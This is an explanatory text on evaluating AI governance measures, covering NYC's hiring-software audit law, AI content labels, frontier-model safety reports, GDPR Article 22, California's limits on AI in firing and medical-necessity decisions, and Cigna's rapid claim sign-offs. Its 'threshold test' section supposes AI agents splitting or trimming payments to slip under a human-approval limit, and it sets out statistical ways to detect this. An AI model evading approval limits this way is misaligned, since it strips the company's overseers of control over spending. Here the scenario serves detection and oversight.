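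She should write down what finding would count against the duty before the first office starts. For example, the records might confirm that the early offices trained their reviewers, gave them enough time and acted on their overrides, yet after a year the early offices catch 32% of seeded errors and the late offices 30%. With a margin of error of about 10 points either way, that result would rule out the 15-point gain the agency had hoped for. If the judgements caseworkers record before seeing the advice also prevail no more often in the early offices, the duty as designed hasn't given caseworkers more influence, and more inspections to enforce it would not help.

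## Testing disclosure rules

Unlike an oversight duty, a disclosure rule gives outsiders information about a decision without changing who makes it, in the hope that their response will lead the organisation to change. For example, a job applicant who learns that an employer ranks candidates by software may apply elsewhere, and an employer that loses enough good applicants may drop the software. Outsiders gain influence only if every step happens, so an evaluator has to follow the information from publication to the organisation's response.

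### The action cycle

In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) studied eighteen disclosure policies, from nutrition labels to company accounts, and described an "action cycle". A discloser, such as a food manufacturer, publishes information the law requires. Users, such as shoppers, take it in and change what they do, and the discloser notices and adjusts its products. An evaluator can split this into five links: the organisation publishes the information, someone notices it, understands it and acts on it, and the organisation changes in response.

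Fung and colleagues separate a policy's effects from its effectiveness. A policy has effects once users change their behaviour, but it is effective only if disclosers then respond in a way that significantly advances its aim. If shoppers read the label on a packet of biscuits and switch to a brand with less sugar but more saturated fat, the label has had an effect without reducing heart disease. *From Food to Finance* (Fung, Graham and colleagues, 2005) describes a similar result with nutrition labels in the United States. Congress wanted to reduce heart disease and cancer, but many shoppers wanted to lose weight, so they counted calories and often kept eating the fats that mattered most for those diseases.

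People use new information when it is valuable to them, fits the way they already decide, and makes sense to them. Los Angeles County's restaurant grades meet all three conditions, because diners see an A, B or C at the door as they choose where to eat. The same grade would be of little use in a town with one restaurant. Safety data sheets on workplace chemicals do badly. In one study that Fung and colleagues cite, workers understood only about 60% of the information on them, and even workers who understand a sheet may be unable to change jobs or persuade their managers to use another chemical.

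The discloser must also be able to detect people's response to the disclosure. Suppose an employer receives 10,000 applications a year and posts a notice about its ranking software. If 5% of applicants find the notice, 20% of those understand it, and 10% of those apply elsewhere, the employer loses 10 applications. The yearly total would vary by about 100 by chance, so the employer would probably not notice the loss.

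### A different chain for regulators

Some disclosure rules are meant for officials. The links have the same names, but different conditions must hold.

| Link | Rule aimed at the public | Rule aimed at a regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Published | The organisation posts the information where people make their choice | The organisation files complete information with the agency |
| Noticed | Many people see it in time | A particular official has the job of reading it |
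| Understood | People without training grasp what it means for them | The official has the expertise and access to check it |
| Acted on | People have an alternative, and enough of them take it | The agency has a legal power and is willing to use it |
| Organisation changes | Losing customers or applicants would cost more than changing | A penalty or refusal would cost more than changing |

US law on mortgage lending includes a chain of the second kind. Banks must disclose their lending by race, gender, income and neighbourhood, and regulators may consider the figures when a bank asks permission to merge. A bank that wants a merger therefore has a reason to care about the figures even if no borrower looks at them.

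Disclosure to a regulator can fail because one post is vacant, whereas disclosure to the public can work even if thousands of people ignore the information, provided that enough others act. Both depend on someone being able to act on the information. Harvard Kennedy School's *Does transparency improve governance* summarises a review of 16 experiments with transparency in development programmes. The reviewers judged 11 of them successful, and success was more likely where consumers had competing options or public officials were willing to act.

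### New York City's law on hiring software

Local Law 144 combines the two chains. It took effect in July 2023 and made New York the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" to screen candidates must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

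The audit reports impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity. An impact ratio is the rate at which the tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most. If a tool advances 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio for women is 0.21/0.30 = 0.7. Under a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination and may prompt an investigation. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* notes that guidance from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, confirms that employers need not act on a bad result.

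*Null Compliance* (2024), the main study of the law's early months, sets out the law's theory of change. Applicants would be able to avoid unfair tools, and employers would fear discrimination cases brought by the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). Both pressures would push employers to use fairer software or none at all.

Employers have a lot of freedom to decide whether the law covers them. A tool counts only if its output is the sole basis for a decision, weighs more than any other criterion, or overrules a conclusion reached in another way. An employer that gives the software's score 40% of the weight, and the interview and the CV 30% each, is covered. If it cuts the score to 30% and raises the others to 35% each, it can use the same software on the same applicants and publish nothing. Employers also choose where on their websites to post the audit, because the city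 keeps no central register.

Auditors have discretion too. The city's rules leave open how an auditor gains access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it (*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, 2024).

### What the researchers found

In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for disclosures by 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined job seeker might. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted a report and 12 a notice.

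The researchers explain why these counts do not establish mass disobedience. An employer with no visible report may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law, may still be looking for an auditor, may be hiding a bad result, or may have posted the report somewhere obscure. They call this uncertainty "null compliance". When they wrote to employers, 26 replied, and 23 of these said that the law did not apply to them. The sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so the rates may differ for warehouse or restaurant work. The students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

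Only 9 of the 386 published impact ratios fell below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8, and several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups.

Selective publication could produce this pattern. Suppose 100 employers commission audits and half get a bad result. If 40 of the 50 with good results publish them, but only 1 of the 50 with bad results does, the public sees 41 reports, of which 98% are good. If employers became more cautious over the years about what they posted, an evaluator tracking published ratios could see steady improvement even though the tools had stayed the same.

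Employers have a clear motive to withhold the figures, because the fine for a violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a discrimination suit that uses published figures could cost far more.

Applicants who did find a report would have learned little from it. The reports were mostly tables with minimal explanation, and none explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply. They also left out the ratio for human reviewers at the same company, which an applicant would need most. A woman who sees a ratio of 0.85 for the software can't tell whether a human recruiter would treat her better. She may ask to be assessed another way, but the employer doesn't have to offer one unless another law requires it.

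### Enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit that found the DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 ineffective. The auditors called the city's 311 hotline posing as people with complaints about hiring software. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the calls never reached the DCWP. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

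The DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving, for example, the auditor's independence, the data and the way companies had posted the results. All 32 companies were known to have published something, so this comparison tests how well officials read reports and provides no evidence about employers that withheld them.

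The DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That is weak support for its position, because officials would have seen little evidence either way. Applicants seldom know whether a tool falls under the law, and most test complaints were misdirected. If the chance of receiving few complaints is 0.99 when most employers comply and 0.95 when most do not, receiving few complaints raises confidence in widespread compliance only from 0.50 to 0.51.

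The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part, including better routing of complaints and more use of the city's technical experts. It refused to study why complaints are so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them. *Don't Try This in New York City*, a November 2026 briefing from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a new commissioner with more staff, more money and a tougher approach. The briefing is about the department's enforcement in general and is not evidence that more employers now publish audits.

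### Where the law failed

The causal chain first broke at publication, and the main fault seems to lie in the law's theory. The test used earlier for the benefits agency shows the problem, because an employer can obey every word of Local Law 144, use ranking software on every applicant and disclose nothing, provided it gives the score slightly less weight. The law's theory assumed that employers would publish results that could be used against them in court. It also assumed that applicants could use the results, an assumption that would probably have failed even if every employer had published them.

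The misrouted calls and superficial reviews are failures of implementation. Better enforcement would reach covered employers that hide their audits, but not those that have arranged to fall outside the law. How much it would help depends on how many employers are in each group, which nobody knows.

The city could find out by demanding hiring records from a random sample of, say, 100 employers, whether or not they had posted anything. If 60 used ranking software and 50 of those were covered by the law but had posted nothing, enforcement would be the larger problem. If 50 of the 60 had instead lawfully kept themselves outside the law's scope, the city council would need to change the definition. *Null Compliance* favours covering any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, whatever the employer says it does with the result.

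Sources disagree on whether the DCWP may make such demands. *Null Compliance* states that the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller's audit found that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the department rarely uses it. If the Comptroller is right, the department could end its reliance on complaints without new legislation.

The law may have had an effect that the counts miss. An employer told the researchers that it had stopped using these tools for jobs in New York. Others may have given the software less weight to escape the law, which would give their recruiters more influence unless only the written policy changed. An evaluator could check whether recruiters gained influence by comparing final decisions with rankings that recruiters recorded before seeing the software's, but would still have to measure discrimination separately.

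An executive order of April 2025 directed federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on discriminatory effects, which weakens the threat of EEOC enforcement. But in December 2025 New York State wrote such claims expressly into its human rights law. The state law change makes a published impact ratio more useful to a rejected applicant's lawyer, and gives an employer with a bad ratio another reason to hide it.

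Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, draws on New York's model but requires notices and no audits, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). It covers tools whose output is a "substantial factor" in an employment decision. That definition is broader than New York's but still depends on how the employer uses the tool, so evaluators there should expect the same difficulty in counting who is covered. They could survey employers' use of hiring software before the law takes effect, which nobody did reliably in New York.

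### The warning from restaurant grades

Even a disclosure rule that everyone obeys can be hard to evaluate. Fung and colleagues present Los Angeles County's restaurant grades, introduced in the late 1990s, as a model of success. They cite research in which restaurants with high grades gained revenue, restaurants with a C lost it, hygiene improved, and hospital admissions for food-related illness fell. The grades became famous through a 2003 study by the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie, which compared Los Angeles with the rest of California from 1995 to 1999 and found that grading had cut these admissions by 20%.

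Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, re-examined this result with more data and concluded that it did not hold up. One of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had struck Southern California in the years before grading began. Illness then fell sharply across the region in 1998, including in counties that had not changed their grading. As a placebo test, Ho and colleagues ran the same analysis on those counties and found the same apparent effect.

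Suppose admissions fell from 100 to 70 in both Los Angeles and the neighbouring counties, and from 100 to 95 in Northern California. Grading appears to have prevented 25 admissions when Los Angeles is compared with Northern California, but none when it is compared with the neighbouring counties, which had the same outbreak.

Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply, stood by their finding that admissions fell in Los Angeles relative to the rest of California. But they reported that the fall was pronounced only relative to central and northern California, and was statistically insignificant relative to the rest of Southern California. Spillover could explain this. If restaurant chains also cleaned up their kitchens in neighbouring counties, a comparison with those counties would understate how much good the grades did. An outbreak that ended across Southern California at the same time explains it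 at least as well.

The re-analysis leaves open whether grades prevent illness. A handful of outbreaks account for most hospital admissions, so a few years of data can easily produce a false positive, and methods that guard against this are too weak to detect even a substantial benefit. The website of the Transparency Policy Project, founded by Fung, Graham and Weil, nevertheless reports falls of 13% to 20%. It also cites evidence that inspectors grew more lenient over time, so better grades may not always mean cleaner kitchens.

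Evidence for the middle of the chain is firmer. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes a project in which researchers worked with San Francisco and the review site Yelp to post hygiene scores online. Posting the scores cut customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to other restaurants. A prominent alert on restaurants with poor hygiene cut them by a further 9%. Restaurants that had received one alert became less likely to get a second, which suggests that the restaurants responded too. These responses happen often and soon after disclosure, whereas serious food poisoning is rare and has many causes.

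An evaluator of Local Law 144 faces the same attribution problem at the end of the causal chain. If racial gaps in hiring narrowed after July 2023, the cause might be the law, a tight labour market, or better software that vendors sold everywhere. The estimated effect might also depend on whether the comparison group is employers in other large cities or in the New York suburbs. The evaluator should choose the comparison groups before seeing the results, run placebo tests on places without the law, and be prepared to limit any claim to what the evidence for the middle links supports.

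### Labels on AI-generated content

Many proposals would require a label on text or images made by AI. Experimenters can test these rules more easily than hiring laws, because they can show the label to a random half of their participants.

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) describes a survey experiment in which 1,601 Americans each read an AI-generated message about a public policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages were about equally persuasive in all three groups. With roughly 530 people in each group, a simple comparison between groups has a margin of error of about 0.12 standard deviations, so the experiment may have missed a small effect.

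*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) used a nationally representative sample of adults in the United Kingdom. People who saw an AI label rated the text as less accurate and were less interested in the policy it described. Their support for the policy and their concern about online misinformation did not change significantly. The drop in perceived accuracy was smaller among people whom the researchers had first made more aware of AI-written text. If that holds outside the survey, labels may have less effect as people get used to AI.

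Research on images is less settled. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) reviews earlier experiments, including a comparison of ten label designs. All ten led people to believe the content was AI-generated or edited. Trust in the label varied with its design, but no label changed how much people engaged with the post. In another experiment, labels reduced belief in AI-generated images, but every image was misleading, so the experiment could not show whether labels also make people doubt harmless posts, or trust a false claim more because the real photograph beside it has no label.

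In these experiments, labels reliably changed what people thought about the source and sometimes what they thought about its accuracy, but rarely what they supported or did. Whether this counts as failure depends on the purpose of the label. A sound argument is still sound if AI wrote it, so a reader who accepts it despite the label may be judging well. If the purpose is to let people who distrust AI advice avoid it, the average effect is the wrong measure. The evaluator should ask participants beforehand whether they want to rely on AI-written advice, then check whether the label brings their choices closer to what they said they wanted.

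Survey experiments also skip the steps in the causal chain that failed in New York. The researcher shows participants the label, whereas the Cornell students often could not find a notice in half an hour. The experiments do not test whether publishers would change what they produce, either. A trial on a working website could measure both by randomising labels across articles and recording who clicks, who leaves and what the editors publish next.

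### Reports by frontier developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, require disclosure from the companies that build the most capable AI models. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a report when they release a new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. RAISE imposes similar duties, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to receive the reports. It covers frontier developers with revenue above $500 million, according to a summary by GLACIS (2026), a compliance vendor.

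Establishing who is covered is easier under SB 53 than under Local Law 144, because SB 53 coverage depends on revenue and the computing power used for training, not on how much weight somebody gives a score. SB 53 lets developers write their own risk thresholds and penalises them for breaking their published framework, so a cautious lawyer may prefer vague commitments. An evaluator can check for this by counting the commitments in each version of a framework that an outsider could test, such as "we will run test X before release" but not "we take safety seriously". Several developers published frameworks before either law, and these provide a baseline.

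The causal chain that runs through the public looks weak for these reports. A diner avoids a C-rated restaurant to protect herself, but a customer who leaves a chatbot because of its developer's safety report is no safer from a catastrophe that would affect everyone. Most of the useful readers are specialists, such as state officials, researchers, journalists and large customers who can write safety terms into contracts. The developer's own employees may be in the best position to use the reports, because they can compare the published framework with what happens at work. SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious dangers.

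SB 53 doesn't require approval before a release, so a California official who finds a report alarming can't block the model. The attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, but officials have almost no direct influence on a release unless the developer has broken its own framework or misled the public. The law may work more slowly, by teaching legislators what to require next. An evaluator should decide whether she is testing enforcement or this slower route, since she would look for penalties and corrected reports in the first case, and for hearings and bills that draw on the reports in the second.

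| Link | What an evaluator could observe |
|---|---|
| Developer publishes | Whether each new model has a report on its release day, what the developer has blacked out, and how many commitments are testable |
| Someone reads it | Staff assigned to the reports, dates on which they opened them, citations by researchers and journalists |
| The reader understands it | Whether officials spot flaws planted in mock reports |
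| The reader acts | Written questions, investigations, penalties, contract terms, bills |
| Developer changes | Revised tests or frameworks, delayed releases, and internal records that give the reason |

The planted flaws adapt the seeded-error test to documents. The evaluator could give officials twenty mock reports, ten of which omit a required assessment or contradict the developer's framework, and count how many of the ten they catch. The Comptroller's second look at 32 New York audits was much the same, but it came two years into enforcement. The test helps an evaluator interpret a lack of enforcement cases. If officials catch nine of the ten flawed reports and bring no cases, developers are probably filing sound reports, but if officials catch only two, the lack of cases is very weak evidence of that.

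Incident reports need a separate check, because developers know about incidents that nobody else has seen. SB 53 also lets the public report incidents, so the two sets of reports can be compared. Suppose developers report 20 incidents in a year, outsiders report 10, and 4 appear on both lists. Developers have then reported 40% of the incidents that outsiders reported, which suggests about 20/0.4 = 50 incidents in all. The true number is probably higher, since a developer has more reason to report an incident that outsiders already know about. Only state officials could do this calculation, because the individual reports are confidential.

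Changes in a developer's behaviour will be difficult to attribute to these laws. The same few companies fall under both laws, many of them already published safety reports, and they may change their tests because of a rival's accident or a customer's demand. Process tracing suits the question better than comparing companies. Internal minutes showing that a developer added a test because of an official's question would be close to a smoking gun. If a new test appeared in the developer's internal drafts before anyone outside had read the report, that would count against the claim that readers caused it, though the developer may have added the test because it expected to have to publish.

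Sheppard's *The Machine Learning Curve* (2026) describes a draft bill, made public in June 2026, that would stop states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. If Congress passed it and it covered SB 53 and RAISE, evaluators could see whether developers kept publishing the same reports once they were no longer required to. They would need dated copies of every framework and report published before the change, so they should start saving them now.

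## Testing limits on delegation to AI

A delegation limit bars an AI system from making certain decisions, so that a refused borrower or a dismissed worker can count on a person having decided. Disclosure rules don't change who decides. A delegation limit is also stricter than an oversight duty, which lets software decide as long as a person can stop it. The two can look alike in practice, because a doctor who signs every denial the software drafts has formally made each decision.

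The theory behind a limit on delegation has four links. The rule reserves a decision for people, a person makes it, that person could have decided otherwise, and the organisation's staff keep enough skill and authority to go on making such decisions. Evaluators have to read the rule closely to check the first link, since many limits apply only when software plays a particular part in the decision. They can test whether the person really decides by planting errors in the AI's advice and by recording the person's judgement before the advice is given. It may take ten years to find out whether the skill lasts.

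### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

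The word "solely" left a gap, which the Court of Justice of the European Union addressed in December 2023 (case C-634/21). A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused consumer loans when the score was too low.

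An evaluator can measure how strongly a decision draws on a score, even though the phrase "draws strongly" sets no percentage. Suppose a lender's guideline asks for a score of 600, and staff approve 85% of applicants who score 600 to 604 and 15% of those who score 595 to 599. The two groups are nearly identical as borrowers, so the score alone changes the chance of a loan by about 70 percentage points.

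The case is evidence of how banks used scores, but not of whether Article 22 gave bank staff more say. The regulation took effect across the EU on one day, which leaves no obvious comparison group, but the December 2023 ruling provides a second date to test. If the drop at the cut-off shrank after the ruling, staff may have started to judge borderline applicants for themselves. If it stayed at 70 points and the only change was a signature on the files, staff probably did not.

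The EDPS suggests a useful default for organisations, which is to treat a system as if it acted alone when operators rely heavily on its recommendations. It offers this as advice on oversight, not as a reading of the law.

### California's law on firing

California's "No Robo Bosses Act" applies from 1 July 2027. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) sets out two triggers:

- An employer may not rely "solely" on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee.
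- An employer that "primarily relies" on such a system must have a person corroborate the decision and must tell the employee in writing. If the person cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it.

An employer that gives software a smaller role than this doesn't have to take either step. New York's hiring law had a similar loophole, but in California, once someone shows that an employer used software for the decision, the employer must prove that it did not primarily rely on the software or that it followed the rules. The California clause refers to "disciplinary or deactivation" decisions, apparently a remnant of an earlier draft, so lawyers may argue over whether it covers dismissals.

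Legislators weakened the review requirement as they revised the bill. An early analysis, the California Legislature's *SB 947*, describes a draft that required an independent investigation whenever software assisted with a decision. A later California Legislature analysis describes a version that required the investigation only when a decision relied primarily on software. The final text lets the reviewer corroborate the output with the same data that produced it. If a faulty warehouse scanner records forty idle minutes and the software flags the worker, the reviewer can corroborate the flag with the scanner's log, which contains the same error. An evaluator could plant such faults in invented cases and compare reviewers who see only the log with reviewers who also hear from the worker.

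It is too early for evidence of the California law's effect, but there is still time to record a baseline. Engadget's *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers* cites a report that one manager in four uses AI "often or all the time" to help choose whom to cut. An OECD survey cited in ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (2026) found that 90% of American managers polled had at least one tool for algorithmic management. Neither figure measures how many employers let software decide alone. If almost none do, the ban on sole reliance can change very little, and any effect must come from the corroboration rule.

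Enforcement may also be weak. The digests in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators dropped workers' right to sue, leaving enforcement to the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, or $100,000 for 200 unlawful dismissals, although a court action can cost an employer more. The written notices will at least let evaluators count the cases in which employers admit primary reliance.

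Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill in 2025. *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (Elletson, 2025) reports that he wanted the state to first assess the effectiveness of partly overlapping privacy regulations. Those regulations now also overlap with the new law, so an evaluator will have trouble separating their effects.

### California's rule on medical necessity

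California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, governs health plans that use software to decide whether care is medically necessary. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), an "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" may not deny, delay or modify care based, in whole or in part, on medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or a competent licensed professional may determine medical necessity, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances.

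This trigger is harder to avoid than the ones above because it applies regardless of how much weight the software carries, and it covers simple rule-based programs as well as machine learning. The ban on delay also means the benefits agency couldn't avoid the rule by having software keep asking for documents until people give up.

California already allowed only clinicians to make denials when it added the clause on software. The new rule should change little for plans that obeyed the old one, and it may not help with plans that ignored the old one unless enforcement is stronger.

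The state has unusually good data for a test. The California Department of Managed Health Care's *Independent Medical Review (IMR) Determinations, Trend* contains every decision since 2001 in which independent reviewers reconsidered a health plan's denial. If reviewers overturned a smaller share of denials after 2024, that would fit the law's theory, but it would need a comparison. In workers' compensation, which is a separate system, the California Department of Industrial Relations (2026) reports that the share overturned fell from 12.7% in 2024 to 10.2% in 2025. A similar drop among health plans could therefore have happened without the law.

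Other states allow a better evaluation design. Seven passed laws on AI in coverage decisions in 2026, and RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) gives start dates from June 2026 in Washington to January 2028 in Illinois. Evaluators could compare early states with late ones, though a national insurer may change its procedures everywhere at once. They could also compare plans within a state, because state insurance rules generally don't apply to plans that employers fund themselves. The Los Angeles Times' *California Law Targets Prior Authorization for 90%-Approved Care* cites a survey in which 67% of covered American workers were in such plans. If the same insurer handles both kinds of plan, a change only in the state-regulated ones would suggest that the law caused it.

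### A signature without a decision

The best-known allegation of an ineffective limit predates SB 1120. The insurer Cigna screened claims with PxDx, a program that compared procedures with the diagnoses Cigna's policies accept for them and sent mismatches to company doctors for sign-off. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* summarises ProPublica's reporting that the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The Hospitalist quotes a former Cigna doctor who said that signing took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

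One medical director allegedly rejected 60,000 claims in a month, according to Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023). In a 160-hour working month, that leaves at most 9.6 seconds per claim.

Cigna offers a rival explanation for the speed. It says in the *Joint Scheduling Report* (2025) that PxDx identifies claims its policies don't cover, which doctors then checked against the codes and basic information submitted. Confirming that a code is missing from a list may take only seconds, but a doctor who does only this is not judging whether the patient needed the care. A federal judge let part of the case proceed because Cigna's own terms required a doctor to evaluate that need, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). The case was still open in August 2026, when the parties filed a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed]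 Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026).

Appeals cannot show how many denials were wrong. Axios reports the claim that about 80% of appealed denials were overturned, but the *Third Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. For 300,000 denials, that would mean 600 appeals and 480 reversals, and the other 299,400 denials would remain unexamined. An evaluator would ask independent doctors to reassess a random sample of denials using the full medical records. If they found few errors, the quick signatures did little harm to patients, but the doctors who signed still had almost no influence on the decisions.

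When reviewers sign off on AI decisions in batches, the wording of the rule determines whether the failure is one of implementation or of theory. Mondaq's *State Legislatures Consider Oversight Of Artificial Intelligence In Health Insurance Decisions* (2026) describes bills in several states, including Pennsylvania and Oklahoma. Pennsylvania's would require a provider to exercise judgement independent of the AI before any adverse decision. Oklahoma's would require a qualified person to review each determination but would let that person rely on the AI's output. Batch signing would break the Pennsylvania rule, which would be an implementation failure. It could be lawful under the Oklahoma rule, and the fault would then lie in the theory behind the rule.

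### Moving the decision or narrowing it

An organisation can also leave the reserved decision to a person but let software act earlier. SB 947 covers discipline and dismissal. The vetoed 2025 bill would also have covered hiring, evaluations, promotions and job assignments, as well as independent contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). An employer could let software give low-scoring workers the worst shifts until they resign, without dismissing anyone.

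If an employer gets around a law that reserves a decision for humans, that decision should become less common and a substitute more common. Suppose dismissals drop from 100 to 60 a year after the law starts, while resignations among workers with low software scores rise from 40 to 80. A better job market could also explain the resignations, so the evaluator checks resignations among workers with high scores. If those haven't changed, the employer has probably replaced some dismissals with resignations.

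Software can shape the corroborating evidence in the same way. Under the law, supervisors' evaluations count as supporting evidence, but a supervisor who copied the software's score into her evaluation adds no independent support. Drafts and timestamps would show whether the score or the evaluation came first.

A person may also decide freely among options that software has already narrowed. The EDPS gives the example of the police in Durham, England, who from 2017 used a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool. Engadget mentions complaints by Meta employees that biased AI tools disproportionately selected people who had taken medical leave for possible redundancy. In such a case, a manager might reject several names and still never see the employees the tool did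 not select.

The evaluator can measure how much a shortlist narrows managers' choices by withholding it at random. Suppose software gives each manager ten names from a department of 400, and she must choose five. In a random half of departments, managers first choose five without seeing the list. If on average only two of their five are among the software's ten, the shortlist would have excluded three of every five people they chose. An override log would not show these exclusions, because managers can only override names they are shown.

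### A threshold test

Some limits require human approval for actions above a certain size. Suppose a company lets its AI agents spend up to 10,000 per payment without approval. An agent could avoid the limit by splitting a larger purchase or trimming it to fit, and either would leave an unusually large number of payments just below 10,000. Economists look for the same pattern, called bunching, to study how people respond to tax thresholds.

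The evaluator uses nearby bands to predict the normal number of payments. If agents made 240 payments between 7,000 and 8,000 and 220 between 8,000 and 9,000, the trend gives 200 between 9,000 and 10,000. Agents actually made 520, so they may have shifted about 320 payments from above 10,000. Random variation around 200 would usually be less than 30 either way, so chance is a poor explanation. She leaves the band just above 10,000 out of the prediction because shifting would have emptied it.

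Evaluators need more than the excess to tell how the payments got into the band, and the number missing above the threshold can help. If agents trimmed orders slightly, about 320 payments should be missing above 10,000. If they split purchases of 18,000 to 20,000 in half, each purchase produced two payments in the band, so only about 160 should be missing. If none are missing, the excess probably has another cause.

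| Explanation for the excess | Data that would support it |
|---|---|
| Agents split purchases | Payments to one supplier, days apart, that add up to more than 10,000 |
| Agents trim orders to fit | Too few payments just above 10,000, followed by top-up orders |
| Agents bargain prices down to the limit | Same goods, lower price, no further order |
| Suppliers price just below 10,000 | The same prices for customers with other limits |
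| Many similar purchases fell due, such as software licences | The excess comes from a few suppliers in one month |
| Staff already bought this way | The same excess before the agents arrived |

The agents' logs may contain stronger evidence, such as a draft order for 19,000 replaced by two for 9,500. The company could also lower the limit to 8,000 in a random half of departments. If the cluster of orders moves to just below 8,000 in those departments and stays where it is in the others, the limit is causing it, because a cluster caused by suppliers' prices or licence renewals would not move.

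The estimate of the excess is too low when an agent splits 17,000 into two payments of 8,500. These payments add to the band just below, which the prediction relies on, and so make the expected number too high. Grouping payments by supplier and week avoids the problem. It also suggests a better rule, which would apply the limit to the total owed to a supplier over a month.

How much influence the company lost depends on what requiring approval would have changed. If agents split 160 purchases and managers normally reject 5% of such requests, the splitting let through about eight purchases that a person would have stopped. If managers approve everything, the company lost no influence from the splitting, and the limit was already failing at a later link in the causal chain.

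### Skill and bargaining power over the years

A limit might work in its first year and fail in its tenth because the people who make the reserved decisions can no longer make them alone. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied examinations that doctors at four Polish centres carried out without AI. Doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of these examinations before the centres introduced an AI aid and in 22.4% afterwards. The patients or the workload may also have changed, so the study suggests but does not prove that using AI weakened the doctors' skills. Doctors made every decision in both periods, so a rule reserving the decision for them would not have prevented the drop.

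An average can hide such a loss for years. Suppose an insurer has 100 clinicians who catch 80% of wrong recommendations unaided. Each year 10% of the staff leave, and their replacements, who have only ever worked with the software, catch 50%. The average falls to 77% after one year, which a test on 400 cases could easily miss, then to about 68% after five years and 60% after ten. Comparing newcomers with veterans would reveal the 30-point gap in the first year. Since newcomers are always less experienced, it would be fairer to compare them with a few recruits who train without the software.

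Another early sign is how well the organisation copes without the system. It could switch the software off for a day in randomly chosen offices, then count errors and unfinished cases. The evaluator should also track how many trainees the organisation takes on, who may change the decision criteria, and whether the contract lets the organisation leave the vendor. Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026) describes a law that comes closer than most to making this link. From January 2027, Californian clinics must take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' ability to exercise independent professional judgement.

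People's bargaining power depends on how many of them an organisation needs as well as on their skill. Kulveit and colleagues argued that institutions heed people partly because they can't run without them, and a delegation limit is meant to preserve that dependence by law. The alleged figures for Cigna show that a signature requirement may preserve little of it. At 60,000 claims a month each, three doctors could have signed all of the roughly 150,000 monthly denials, whereas spending ten minutes on each claim would have taken about 156 doctors. If three doctors refused to sign, the company would have a staffing problem for a week or two, but a refusal by 156 could change its policy.

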